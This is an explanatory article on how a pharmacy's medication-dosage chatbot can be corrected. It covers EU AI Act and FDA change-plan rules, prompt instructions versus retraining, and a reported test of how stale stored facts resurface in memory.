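A dosage bot could count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, while a general chatbot that people ask about ibuprofen may not. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules would apply to such products from 2 August 2027 and to listed uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules to no later than August 2028 for products and December 2027 for listed uses. Under either timetable, the product rules don't yet apply in December 2026. The original date for hiring systems has passed, so whether the rules apply to them now depends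 on the postponement.

Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The company can then make the authorised changes without a new application each time, provided it follows the plan.

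A plan for a dosage device might allow retraining every three months on pharmacists' corrections, provided that accuracy for children falls by no more than one percentage point. At 90% accuracy, measuring the change with a one-point margin of error would take two independent samples of about 7,000 children's cases each. Extending the device from adults to infants would probably require a new application, because such plans are meant to keep a device within its intended use.

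These rules suit scheduled updates better than a model that changes after every conversation. They also don't guarantee that a correction works. A company could follow its plan exactly and still release a bot that asks for the age only when the question is about ibuprofen.

### Retraining or changing what surrounds the model

The pharmacy could add the pharmacist's sentence to the bot's instructions this afternoon instead of retraining the bot, and delete it tomorrow if it caused trouble. This wouldn't erase anything the bot had learned, but it would protect only customers of that product. As corrections accumulate, the instructions get longer, each request costs more to process, and the model has more trouble identifying which lines apply.

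Memory has a different weakness, because stored facts go out of date. Suppose the bot has saved that a customer's son is 11, and the customer later says he has turned 12. If the software leaves "11" out of the next prompt but keeps it in the store, a later search may retrieve it.

Smith (2026), in *Interview with Minji Park*, reports a test with 44 conversations in which a user replaced an earlier fact. Park and her colleagues compared deleting the old line from the prompt with retracting it from the stored state that the model reads. Both methods gave the same accuracy at first, between 66% and 71% for three small models. On the next turn, the deleted line returned in 31 of the 44 cases and the retracted line in none. The difference follows largely from how the two systems work, and the researchers haven't tested theirs with live users. Still, a company can avoid this failure by making sure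 that a user's correction changes the stored state, not just the current conversation.

Retraining is more attractive when the correction requires judgement, such as recognising that a question about "something for her temperature" is really about a dose. But removing one correction is then much harder than deleting a line, unless the developer kept it in a separate adapter instead of the shared weights.

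For the dosage rule, the pharmacy could start with an instruction and add training if the bot still missed too many indirect questions. The developer should then test the new model with and without the instruction. If the model asks for an age only when the instruction is present, the training hasn't taught it the rule, and someone who later cuts the instruction to shorten the prompt could bring back the original error.
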